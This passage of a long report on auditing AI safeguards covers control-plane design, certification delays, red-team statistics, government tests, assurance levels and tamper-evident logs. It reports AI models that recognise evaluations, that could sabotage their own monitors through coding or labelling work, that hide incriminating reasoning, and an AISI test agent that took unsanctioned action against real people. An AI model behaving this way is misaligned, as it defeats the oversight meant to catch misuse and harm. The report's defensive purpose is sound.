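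*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), partly fills the gap by including integrity among its aims and the poisoning of training data among the threats it covers. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI developers. They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

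The draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare. Developers would keep their most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Inside it, small "weight enclaves" would hold the models and run only tested and signed code. Outside data would first go to a separate staging area for screening, and a person would review anything flagged. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no existing screening method is good enough against sophisticated attackers.

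An auditor would object that the draft lets a company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit its facilities, which is weak oversight. The draft also treats a misaligned AI model as a kind of insider threat but leaves measures specific to that threat for later versions. It is only version 0.1, and nobody has shown that a working AI company can meet it. According to MATS's *Guy*, a profile of a task-force researcher, the team is building mock SL5 data centres with leading developers.

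### Certifying a component

FIPS 140-3 is the US and Canadian government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects keys. It has four security levels. AI developers would need such modules to sign safeguard rules, and the SL5 draft requires FIPS 140-3 modules for its network encryption. An accredited laboratory tests each module and sends its report to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs with a Canadian agency. According to NIST, a validated module goes on the active list for five years.

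Common Criteria is an international standard that covers a wider range of security products, such as firewalls and operating systems. The manufacturer states what the product protects against, often using a template for that type of product, and a laboratory checks the claims. Seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs) indicate how thorough the evaluation was. The highest, EAL7, requires mathematical proofs about the design, so in practice it suits only small products. A high EAL doesn't mean the product resists more kinds of attack, because the manufacturer may have made narrow claims. As with FIPS 140-3, the certificate applies to a particular version and configuration. In 2026, the US scheme changed its rules on how long certificates last (Corsec, 2026).

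### When a fix outruns its certificate

Each certificate applies to a particular version of a module, so when a manufacturer fixes a flaw, the old certificate doesn't automatically cover the patched version. The programme has shorter procedures for some updates, but the user must still choose between a certified module with a known flaw and a patched one without a certificate.

FedRAMP (2026), the US government's approval programme for cloud services, described a similar dilemma when certificates under the older standard, FIPS 140-2, were about to expire in September. A cloud company could keep the old module or switch to a replacement still awaiting its certificate. FedRAMP told companies to record either choice as an open vulnerability and declined to say which was better.

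SafeLogic's *What Happens on September 21, 2026* reports that the government's part of the process takes an average of 542 days under FIPS 140-3, up from 367 under FIPS 140-2. SafeLogic sells cryptographic modules, but it attributes the figures to the programme. Lawlor (2025) counted 236 modules in process in September 2025 and only seven certificates issued that August and September. He estimated that the programme had about 15 staff.

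Most of the delay came from waiting for review to start. sec-certs' *AWS Nitro Card Security Engine SSMAE* tracks an Amazon module that spent at least 377 days in the process up to June 2026, with 329 days of waiting and 48 days of review, including replies to comments. sec-certs' *Intel FNIC Control Plane Cryptographic Module* shows 250 days of waiting and 91 days of review for an Intel module.

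The queue has since shrunk considerably. On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* contained 182 modules and showed 174 of them. Only 12 of the 174 were waiting for a review to begin, and eight of those had waited less than a month. The other four, all SK hynix storage drives, had waited 11 to 15 months.

Even so, the process takes months. *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026) announced that SafeLogic had submitted a module on 19 May and expected a certificate before the end of the year. On 24 November, 189 days after submission, SafeLogic and the programme were still resolving comments. Laboratory testing takes additional time. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the whole process takes 18 to 30 months and costs $200,000 or more, although its figures date from when the queue was longer. NIST is trying to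 automate parts of the process and published a draft guide, described in its *New Publication*, for comment until June 2026.

Software developers keep working while a version is under review. Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026) reported that version 1.0.0 of the cryptographic module for the Go programming language was still in review while the team prepared version 1.26.0 for validation.

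Certification delays would be a bigger problem for AI safeguards. Within 84 days of launching Fable 5, Anthropic had retrained both its cyber and biology classifiers and released a successor to the model. SafeLogic's module had already been in process for more than twice that long without receiving a certificate. At that pace, a certificate for either of the original classifiers would have arrived after Anthropic had replaced the classifier. Worse, a company might delay an urgent retraining to keep its certificate valid.

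Certification could still work for the parts that change slowly, such as the signing module and perhaps the gate. The classifier needs a different arrangement, in which an auditor approves the release procedure and every new version must pass a fixed set of tests before the gate accepts it. In an emergency, the company could release a stricter classifier at once and finish the remaining tests afterwards.

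### Requirements for a safeguard control plane

These standards suggest a fairly short list of requirements for the control plane:

- Every route to the model passes through the gate. The company keeps a list of routes, compares it with network records, and gives any exemption an end date.
- Two people must approve any change that loosens a rule, adds an exemption or replaces a classifier. An AI agent cannot be one of the two.
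- Changing safeguards requires separate credentials. The people who train or sell the model cannot do it with their everyday accounts, and no single person can use the signing key alone.
- The monitored model has no write access to the rules, the classifier, the classifier's training data or the logs.
- The gate accepts only signed versions from an approved list. An automatic check compares what is running with what people approved, at least daily, since NERC's 35 days would be too slow for safeguards that change every few weeks.
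- The gate fails closed, meaning that it blocks requests when it receives no verdict.
- Staff regularly practise restoring the safeguards after an attack, and they time the exercise.

Two-person approval can be dangerous in an emergency. In commentary that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, NIST tells organisations to consider this risk when public safety requires an immediate response. One person should therefore be able to tighten a rule or stop a model, with a colleague reviewing the decision afterwards. An auditor should also check how quickly the second person usually approves requests, because ten seconds is too short for a real review and effectively leaves the decision to one person.

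The ban on write access is hard to enforce because developers use models to write software and label training data. A model could therefore influence its own monitor without logging in to the control plane. A coding agent might introduce a subtle fault into the gate, or mislabel the examples that teach a classifier what to block. The SL5 draft addresses a similar problem by letting models run experiments in confined environments outside the weight enclaves, but allowing code into an enclave only after testing and signing. A developer could treat the control plane the same way, letting models suggest changes but allowing only people to approve them and bring them in.

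A gate that fails closed blocks requests when its classifier crashes, which causes an outage. Banerjee and Aarne observe that outages reduce revenue, so companies have strong commercial reasons to keep services available. The same incentive pushes developers towards failing open, which lets requests through unchecked. An auditor should therefore test that the gate fails closed by disconnecting the classifier in a copy of the live system and sending requests. A company could limit the lost revenue by passing requests to a weaker model during the outage, as Anthropic already does with requests that its classifier flags. Agents need a planned way to stop, since one that halts halfway through moving a database could do damage. Failing closed helps only when the classifier returns no verdict, not when it wrongly approves a request.

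A recovery drill might begin with a stolen signing key. Staff would revoke it, restore the last trusted rules from an offline copy and confirm that every gate has received them. Recovering from a poisoned classifier is harder because the previous version may contain the same backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical coding model whose developer discovers sabotage nine months after release. A company that retrains its classifier every six weeks would have released about six versions in that time. It would need copies of older versions and records of each one's training data to find a version it could trust.

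### What the AI-specific texts cover

NIST already publishes SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls. The catalogue includes two-person approval but leaves each organisation to decide which actions need it. NIST plans to fill in such blanks for AI through overlays, which adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists five planned uses, including single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. (NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order told US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".)

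Progress has been slow. NIST has issued a concept paper and an outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), which covers only predictive AI, such as systems that score loan applications. The overlay for developers would be the most useful for safeguards. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) says this overlay could link the catalogue to NIST's guidance on secure development and on preventing misuse of models, but that the work depends on resources NIST was still waiting for. Auditors can't yet use any of this material as a criterion.

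The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has gone further with its AI Controls Matrix. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) calls for an independent assessment at least once a year, and for policies that trigger further audits after significant changes such as retraining. Under the guidelines, auditors should check that the company signs its model files, detects departures from the approved configuration and retests its controls after an update. They should also check its defences against harmful inputs and outputs, including regular red-team exercises.

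That covers much of the list above, with some important differences. The guidelines on deployment call for documented, role-based approval before a company releases a model, which a single approver could satisfy. The guidelines on agents describe the model's own refusals and output filters as the "first line of security boundary enforcement". Refusals are useful, but by Anderson's standard they cannot be a boundary against the model itself, because an agent trying to get around its restrictions won't stop itself.

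ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for how organisations manage AI. It requires them to assess risks, assign responsibilities, choose controls and explain any they leave out. Certificates normally last three years, with yearly audits. Certification shows that a company manages AI in an orderly way, but not that the gate fails closed or that no single person can switch off a monitor. The Cloud Security Alliance lists ISO 42001 reports among the evidence auditors may collect, but an auditor who accepted one without checking the control plane would learn little about whether someone could tamper with the safeguards.

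None of these texts yet gives auditors a way to grade safeguards by the effect of losing them, as NERC does for grid systems. They are also weak on the threat of the model acting as an insider, which the SL5 draft leaves for later. The Cloud Security Alliance expects companies to retest their controls after an update, but its guidelines on input and output validation set no pass mark that a retrained classifier must reach before it is deployed.

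## Testing whether safeguards work

A developer has to decide what a retrained classifier must achieve before anyone can set a pass mark for it. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, makes this the first of five steps for evaluating safeguards against misuse. The developer turns its usage policy into requirements. For example, a ban on malicious cyber attacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model. The developer should also name the attackers it has in mind. It then lists its safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. AISI wants outsiders to gather some of the evidence or assess it.

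Under this method, developers choose their own mix of tests. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least effort, because they can catch a misconfigured classifier before a red team spends a week on attacks that would mostly reveal the misconfiguration.

### Five kinds of test

The easiest test is a configuration check. The tester lists the routes to the model, sends a harmless marker request down each one, and checks whether it reached the approved version of every safeguard. The tester should report the share of routes covered and what each safeguard can do on each route, because a safeguard can be switched on but limited. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for signs that a customer's agent is exceeding its instructions. OpenAI doesn't apply it to one programming interface, because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time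 there. For some requests through another interface, the monitor can raise an alert but can't pause the conversation, because nothing links the requests. Even full coverage shows only that the safeguards are running, and they may still fail to recognise a dangerous request.

To test whether safeguards work, a tester can plant test cases in ordinary traffic without telling the staff who review alerts. Airports use a similar method, with software that inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. The planted cases are requests or agent actions that the safeguards should catch, and they use dummy data and credentials so that a miss does no harm. The tester measures how many cases the safeguards flag and how long reviewers take to act on each alert. Someone outside the review team keeps a list of the planted cases so that none are reported to the police as real. OpenAI ran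 a simpler test for GPT-5.6, using prompts that red-teamers had written while attempting six tasks related to new biological threats. OpenAI reports that its safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts. A high catch rate applies only to the kinds of case that testers thought to include.

Replaying past incidents adds cases that nobody would have thought to invent. The tester rebuilds the environment in which a model misbehaved, switches on the current safeguards and counts the bad actions they catch. When OpenAI did this for its long-running agents, one of the misses it rated low severity was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. OpenAI may have rated it low because the command timed out before it ran. It would be safer to grade a miss by what the action would have done if it had worked, since otherwise good luck improves the score.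 OpenAI had rebuilt its safeguards in response to incidents like these, so passing the replay doesn't show that they would catch a new kind of incident. A developer could get better evidence by withholding a few incidents from the team that designs the safeguards.

In a red-team exercise, people or other AI systems search for failures that nobody has recorded. The organiser gives them an objective, a level of access and a time limit, and measures how much effort they need. For Astra, OpenAI asked four private firms to attack the model with its safeguards on. Unlike ordinary users, the firms could see which stage had blocked a request. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to elicit prohibited behaviour without making the model much worse at the task. OpenAI's own searches, which had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies,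 found new jailbreaks that elicited help with developing exploits, and the company added mitigations. When a red team finds no jailbreak, the result therefore applies only to those testers, with the access and time they had.

Shutdown and recovery drills test both the staff and the controls they use. On an unannounced date, the tester raises a realistic alert about a running agent and times each step until every copy has stopped. The tester can use OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing an agent as a deadline. Staff then restore the safeguards from a trusted backup, which is also timed. The tester should also check for anything that could restart the agent, such as a scheduled job that runs an hour later. But a successful drill with one cooperative agent during working hours doesn't show that staff could stop several hundred at once, or one that was trying to keep running.

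In any test that involves an agent, the agent may also notice the test and behave better than usual, which leaves the monitor with no misbehavior to catch. When AISI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage AI safety research, the model showed awareness of the evaluation in 3.2% of cases in one version and 9% in another, according to OpenAI. In an exercise that AISI described in April 2026, an agent inside one of its sandboxes identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite initial countermeasures.

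### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a tester sends n harmful requests and the safeguard catches all of them. If its true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any miss rate that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The limit is where (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

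upper bound on the miss rate ≈ 3 / n

If a safeguard misses nothing in 100 trials, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a miss, and more if the safeguard misses any.

| Miss rate to rule out | Trials with no misses | Trials with one miss | Trials with two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
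| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

The number of trials needed soon becomes impractical. For a service that receives ten dangerous requests a day, SIL 1 would require a classifier to miss at most one in 42,000. To show that the classifier meets this limit, a tester would need about 126,000 trials without a miss.

Many test sets also contain fewer independent trials than they appear to. If a tester writes 30 requests and has a model reword each one 100 times, the set has 3,000 prompts, but if the classifier treats all the versions of a request alike, they are worth little more than 30 trials, and the upper bound on the miss rate is near 10%. Similarly, if 3,000 clean trials are spread evenly over ten subjects, each subject gets only 300, so the tester can claim a miss rate below 1% for any one subject, but not below 0.1%.

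Retesting after a repair can mislead too. If the classifier misses four cases and the developer trains it on those four, a clean result on the same 3,000 cases shows mainly that the classifier has learned the test, so the tester needs a fresh sample. OpenAI partly addressed this in its tests of known jailbreaks by generating half the prompts with an attacker model that it had not used to produce training data. Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts, with a 95% confidence interval from 95.6% to 98.7%, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. That gap exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI had its attackers write the prompts to beat earlier models. The test also left out the classifiers and other safeguards around the model.

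Testers can run fewer trials by concentrating them where they are most informative. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that continues an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. Testers have to fix the stopping rule in advance, because stopping whenever the results look good tends to understate the miss rate.

### False alarms

A monitor that checks 10 million agent actions a day, nearly all of them harmless, and wrongly flags 0.1% would produce 10,000 false alerts a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 833 hours, or more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts. If ten of the day's actions were dangerous and the monitor caught nine, reviewers would see about 1,100 false alerts for every real one, and they would probably not stay attentive enough to recognise it.

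A second automated reviewer could help. If it dismisses 99% of the false alarms, people have only about 100 to check each day. But it will also dismiss some real cases. If it dismisses one in ten of them, the share of dangerous actions that reach a person falls from 90% to 81%. Testers should therefore measure the whole chain, from the action to the person's decision, because the chain can perform poorly even when each stage performs well.

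Safeguard tests should report misses and false alarms together, since a developer can reduce either at the expense of the other by moving the threshold. SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses biological risks from AI, tested a safeguarded configuration of Astra. It refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also reports that it wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm the extra refusals prevent, which the test doesn't measure.

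### Why attackers break the arithmetic

The 3,000 trials and the 0.1% false-alarm rate are both based on a fixed mix of requests or actions, so neither figure holds against an attacker who adapts. Such an attacker will look for requests or actions that the classifier misses. They can also produce harmless activity that looks suspicious, which raises the false-alarm rate until reviewers fall behind.

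In one set of tests, OpenAI gives an automated attacker a budget of attempts. The attacker can change its strategy in response to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt. The resulting curve shows how well the model holds up as the budget grows. This is more useful than a single refusal rate, but OpenAI tested the model without its surrounding safeguards.

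When people carry out the attack, testers report how much expert effort the first failure took. AISI looks for a universal jailbreak, one attack that works across a range of malicious requests to the same model. A strong one must draw out answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to break the first with a publicly known method. The second required a new attack that took more than seven hours, about 40 times the effort. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

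A figure like seven hours is hard to interpret without details of the testers' skill, their access and any help from other AI systems. It is also a single result, and another team might have succeeded in the first hour by luck. If the testers find nothing, the time they spent is only a lower bound on the time needed to defeat the safeguards, so short tests are a serious limitation. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), SecureBio had four business days to assess Astra before release, while a voluntary standard for evaluators suggests that at least 20 are often necessary.

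Human hours will probably become a less informative measure of effort as attackers automate their work. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Testers should also report how much computing power they use. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red-teaming of Astra used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip. This estimate covers only running the model under attack, so the full effort was larger.

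To judge whether seven hours is enough, a developer also needs to know how many attackers would give up sooner. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A hypothetical developer uses an "uplift model" to estimate how far its safeguards deter or delay real misuse. The inputs are red-teaming results and estimates of the AI model's dangerous capabilities and of the threat. The developer keeps measuring after release, perhaps by paying people who report jailbreaks, and strengthens the safeguards or changes the deployment if the estimated risk becomes unacceptable.

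This approach connects a test result to a decision, which a refusal rate alone can't do. Its inputs are uncertain because nobody has good data on how many people would try to misuse a model or how long they would persist. But if a developer writes down its guesses, an auditor can challenge them.

### Rehearsed attacks on banks and nuclear plants

Banks have dealt with adaptive attackers for longer than AI developers have. In 2014 the Bank of England launched CBEST, a scheme in which testers try to break into the live systems of important financial firms. Each firm hires one accredited company to research who might attack it and how, and another to carry out a realistic attack based on that research. Only a small control group inside the firm knows about the exercise, so the security staff respond as they would to a real intrusion. Afterwards the firm draws up a plan to fix the weaknesses,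 and its regulators follow its progress.

The European Central Bank and national central banks in the EU published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Each country decides how to adopt it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms that the authorities select to undergo such exercises, called threat-led penetration tests. The active attack lasts at least 12 weeks, and the attackers and defenders later review it together to see what the defenders missed.

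American nuclear plants test their security with force-on-force exercises. A mock attack team with laser-equipped weapons tries to reach equipment whose destruction could damage the reactor, and the plant's guards try to stop it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees the exercises and evaluates the guards. It also sets the "design basis threat", which describes the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat. Some of its details are secret.

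| Exercise | Who attacks | How often | Who sees the results | What the operator must fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBEST | Accredited private testers | When regulators ask | The firm and its regulators; the Bank of England publishes anonymised themes | Weaknesses in a plan that supervisors follow |
| TIBER-EU | Outside testers hired by the firm | National authorities decide | The firm and the authority overseeing the test | Weaknesses in the firm's remediation plan |
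| DORA | Outside testers; some firms may use their own staff for two tests out of three | At least every three years, unless the authority changes the interval | The firm; the authority receives a summary and the plan | Weaknesses in a plan sent to the authority |
| Force-on-force | A trained team supplied by the industry | At least every three years, plus the plant's own yearly exercises | The plant and the NRC; Congress receives a yearly report | Serious weaknesses promptly, with temporary protection until then |

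These schemes have conflicts of interest. In 2004 the nuclear industry chose Wackenhut, which guarded about half of the plants, to supply the mock attackers. Critics reasonably asked how hard its attackers would try to beat its own guards. Banks also choose and pay their testers, which is one reason regulators follow the exercises closely.

AI developers could copy most of the design. A small control group could arrange an attack on the live safeguards without warning the people who answer alerts. A written description of the attacker would serve as the design basis threat and satisfy part of AISI's first step. The duty to fix what the testers find also seems essential, because without it a company could ignore the weaknesses it paid to find.

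The three-year interval would be too long for AI safeguards, which can change every few weeks. A developer could run a full exercise every year and repeat the cheaper tests with each new version. The developer would also need a way to stop an exercise involving AI agents, because the test can cause harm. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AISI found that its agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI has since changed the security of its test environment and says more work remains.

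### What the government institutes have found

AISI has the largest published record of safeguard tests by a government. By December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. Basic, widely available attacks broke some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours. The same model could also be much easier to break on other subjects than on biological misuse, where developers have concentrated their defences. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a good result in biology also holds for cyber attacks.

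A more capable model does not necessarily have better safeguards. AISI used results from a public competition to compare models' scores on a science benchmark with how well they resisted attack. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort developers put into them. This means developers can improve weak safeguards if they choose to.

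In 2026, AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 against malicious cyber use. Its experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied for the test, including when the model acted as an agent over several turns, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final configuration. The six hours can't be compared directly with the seven hours in the earlier biology test, because the subject and the system were different.

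AISI also tests monitors that look for misbehaviour by the model itself. With GPT-5.6 Sol, monitors that saw only the model's actions were much less reliable than those that could also read its reasoning. OpenAI reports that the monitors worked best with the original reasoning rather than a summary. Astra, a newer model, is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning, so a developer would have to repeat the test rather than assume that the same monitor will work as well. In July 2026, AISI published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors of frontier AI companies.

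Some safeguards are inside the model and need a different test. In October 2026, AISI reported on openly downloadable protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The filtering was effective and selective, but its effects didn't necessarily survive further training. Testers of a downloadable model therefore have to try modifying it, because its developer can't stop users from doing so.

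The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has published less about safeguards. In its best-known test, from July 2025, it found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could use a computer on someone's behalf. They could have let a sophisticated attacker control that computer during a session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problems within one business day. The attack combined conventional software flaws with a weakness specific to AI, so a team that knew only one field might well have missed it.

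In September 2025, CAISI reported a simpler test on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Because the test used a known technique, the 8% doesn't show how well the American models would have resisted an expert who kept trying. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, another Chinese model, but they measured its hacking ability.

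BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI* (2025) summarises OpenAI's account of how AISI helped it test and improve its safeguards in 2025. The testers had access to non-public tools and details of the safeguards' design, and OpenAI built special test configurations in response to their results. It then measured improvements to its monitoring against the universal jailbreaks that AISI had found. Testers with only a customer's account would probably have needed longer to find the same weaknesses, and might have concluded that a safeguard was strong when they had only lacked the access to break it.

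## What auditors can see and how they can verify it

Limited access affects every part of an audit, not only red-team tests. An auditor who reads only the documents a company selects can't tell whether staff follow them. An auditor who tests a copy of a safeguard has to assume the copy matches the version in use. An audit report should therefore state which conclusions rely on evidence the auditor checked and which rely on the company's unverified statements.

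### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues designed their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear. The table gives their January 2026 estimates. They consider the cost estimates very uncertain, and the dates for the top two levels assume that significant investment begins soon.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasibility and cost |
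|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system from the outside, with its classifiers on or off; some internal documents; a few key staff | Most of what the company says | Possible now; $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | One or more systems, with partial access to their internals; samples of logs; safety cases; decision records; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | Early to mid-2026; $1 million or more |
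| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, system and decision, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027; several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | That nobody has a completely new way to cheat or has broken well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027; several million dollars a year |

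OpenAI's 30-minute pause rule shows how the levels differ. At AAL-1, an auditor could read the rule, interview the people responsible and perhaps watch a demonstration. At AAL-2, the auditor could pull a sample of past alerts and check how each one ended. At AAL-3, the auditor would see every alert as it came in. At AAL-4, the auditor would also search for training runs that the company had hidden from the monitor and from auditors.

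Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-1 seems too weak for a safeguard audit. An AAL-1 audit can show that a classifier blocks certain attacks this week, but not that a monitor ran all year. Some other industries wouldn't call such a short engagement an audit. AAL-2 is the first level at which the auditor compares the company's policies with what its staff did.

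Brundage and colleagues say in their summary that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, although they later call AAL-3 "very difficult" and only AAL-4 infeasible. The main obstacle is that an auditor at these levels has to be confident that nothing important is missing. Someone can disable a safety feature in a moment or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and either act can have large consequences. They suggest rewards for whistleblowers as well as technical checks, since an employee may know about something that no log contains.

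A single level for a whole audit can also hide large differences in how strong the evidence is for each finding. An auditor might have cryptographic evidence that the gate ran, but only a manager's word that the night shift has authority to stop a training run. Stating the basis of each finding separately would be clearer. The auditor should note in the report where they relied on a company attestation, a formal statement that they couldn't check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, once received an attestation from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

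### How much access evaluators get

That example comes from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which proposes three access levels for outside evaluators. These levels describe what an evaluator receives, whereas the AALs describe how confident an auditor can be.

- At access level 1, evaluators can query the model and read its answers and reasoning. They also get versions without safety training, and basic information about the training data and safeguards.
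- Access level 2 adds some of the numbers behind each answer, such as the probability of each token, and lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. They also learn how the company ran its internal tests.
- At access level 3, evaluators can examine and change the model's internal activity. They receive full internal test reports and details of how the company assembled its training data.

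Developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice are expected to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues match their three access levels to the three standards in the Code: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. All three levels allow at least 20 business days, which is appropriate for most evaluations under the Code. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about one week.

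For safeguard auditors, access to the classifiers matters most. At level 1, auditors can switch the classifiers on and off to measure how many harmful answers they prevent. At level 2, they can see how the classifier responded to each request. If it gives scores, auditors can use the requests it barely blocked to decide where to attack next. At level 3, they can test the classifier separately from the model, so they can run thousands of trials without waiting for the model to answer each one. At this level, they also see the thresholds and the prompts used to train the safeguards.

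Charnock and colleagues think level 2 is clearly within reach for leading developers. They report that no outside evaluator had yet tried full internal access on a closed model. Their levels are designed for evaluating a model's capabilities, so even level 3 doesn't include alert records or configuration histories. An evaluator could therefore know a classifier's exact threshold without knowing whether the classifier was running last month.

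### The tested system and the live one

Even complete access to a test system is of limited use if the live system behaves differently. Volkswagen exploited this for years with its diesel cars. American regulators measured exhaust fumes in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a fixed driving pattern. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signals such as speed and steering wheel position, and then ran the emissions controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

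Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference in 2014 by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and issued a software update, but the excess emissions continued. In September 2015 the company admitted what it had done, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

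An AI developer could recognise an auditor in much the same way, from the account, the network address or the style of the prompts, and apply stricter rules. This could also happen without any intent to deceive. Astra is stricter with accounts that look risky, and a red team's account may well look risky after a week of attacking the model. The red team would then be testing stricter safeguards than a new customer would face.

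A more ordinary mismatch affected the test of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, when a configuration issue prevented AISI from checking the safeguards OpenAI had updated after the institute's jailbreak. The Decoder places the issue in the deployed version, while Digital Watch doesn't say where it was. The location matters because a fault in a copy made for testing would only have spoiled the test, but a fault in the live system could have left the public with weaker safeguards than OpenAI intended.

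*GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports OpenAI's statement that its own external red-teaming had confirmed that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. Transformer objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for this. That is a fair criticism of the final check, although AISI's attack led to changes before anyone had to rely on them. Transformer also accepts that other measures, such as banning suspicious accounts, add some protection. A developer could avoid the problem by scheduling time for a retest after the last fix. The tester could also repeat the original jailbreak from an ordinary account on launch day.

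Developers often test stand-ins for the live system as well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says most of its results come from an offline setting. OpenAI generally treats them as good evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses the same model with more computing power, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the difference could matter. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* describes estimating how the model would behave with real users by having it rewrite the last reply in conversations with the previous model. This is a sensible way to test before release, but the users in those conversations were responding to the older model, and nobody was yet trying to break the new one.

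An auditor can also examine the live system correctly but draw too broad a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues call it "portfolio blindness" when an auditor checks the best-known product while a riskier version runs elsewhere. For instance, an auditor who examined Claude Fable 5 thoroughly would learn little about the less restricted Mythos 5.

### Logs that reveal tampering

An auditor who wants to find out whether anyone disabled a monitor in March depends on the company's logs, which the company could edit before handing them over. Two kinds of log make such edits detectable. Both use hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from data. Changing a single character produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same hash.

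In a hash-chained log, each entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so a change to an old entry breaks the links after it. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for AI agents, describes a system that records every update to a language model in such a log. But an auditor who wants to confirm an early entry has to recompute all the later links, which could mean a billion hashes.

A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter:

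1. The logging system hashes every entry.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which halves the number of hashes.
3. It repeats the second step until only one hash, the root, is left. A billion entries take 30 rounds, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion.
4. The company gives the root to the auditor.

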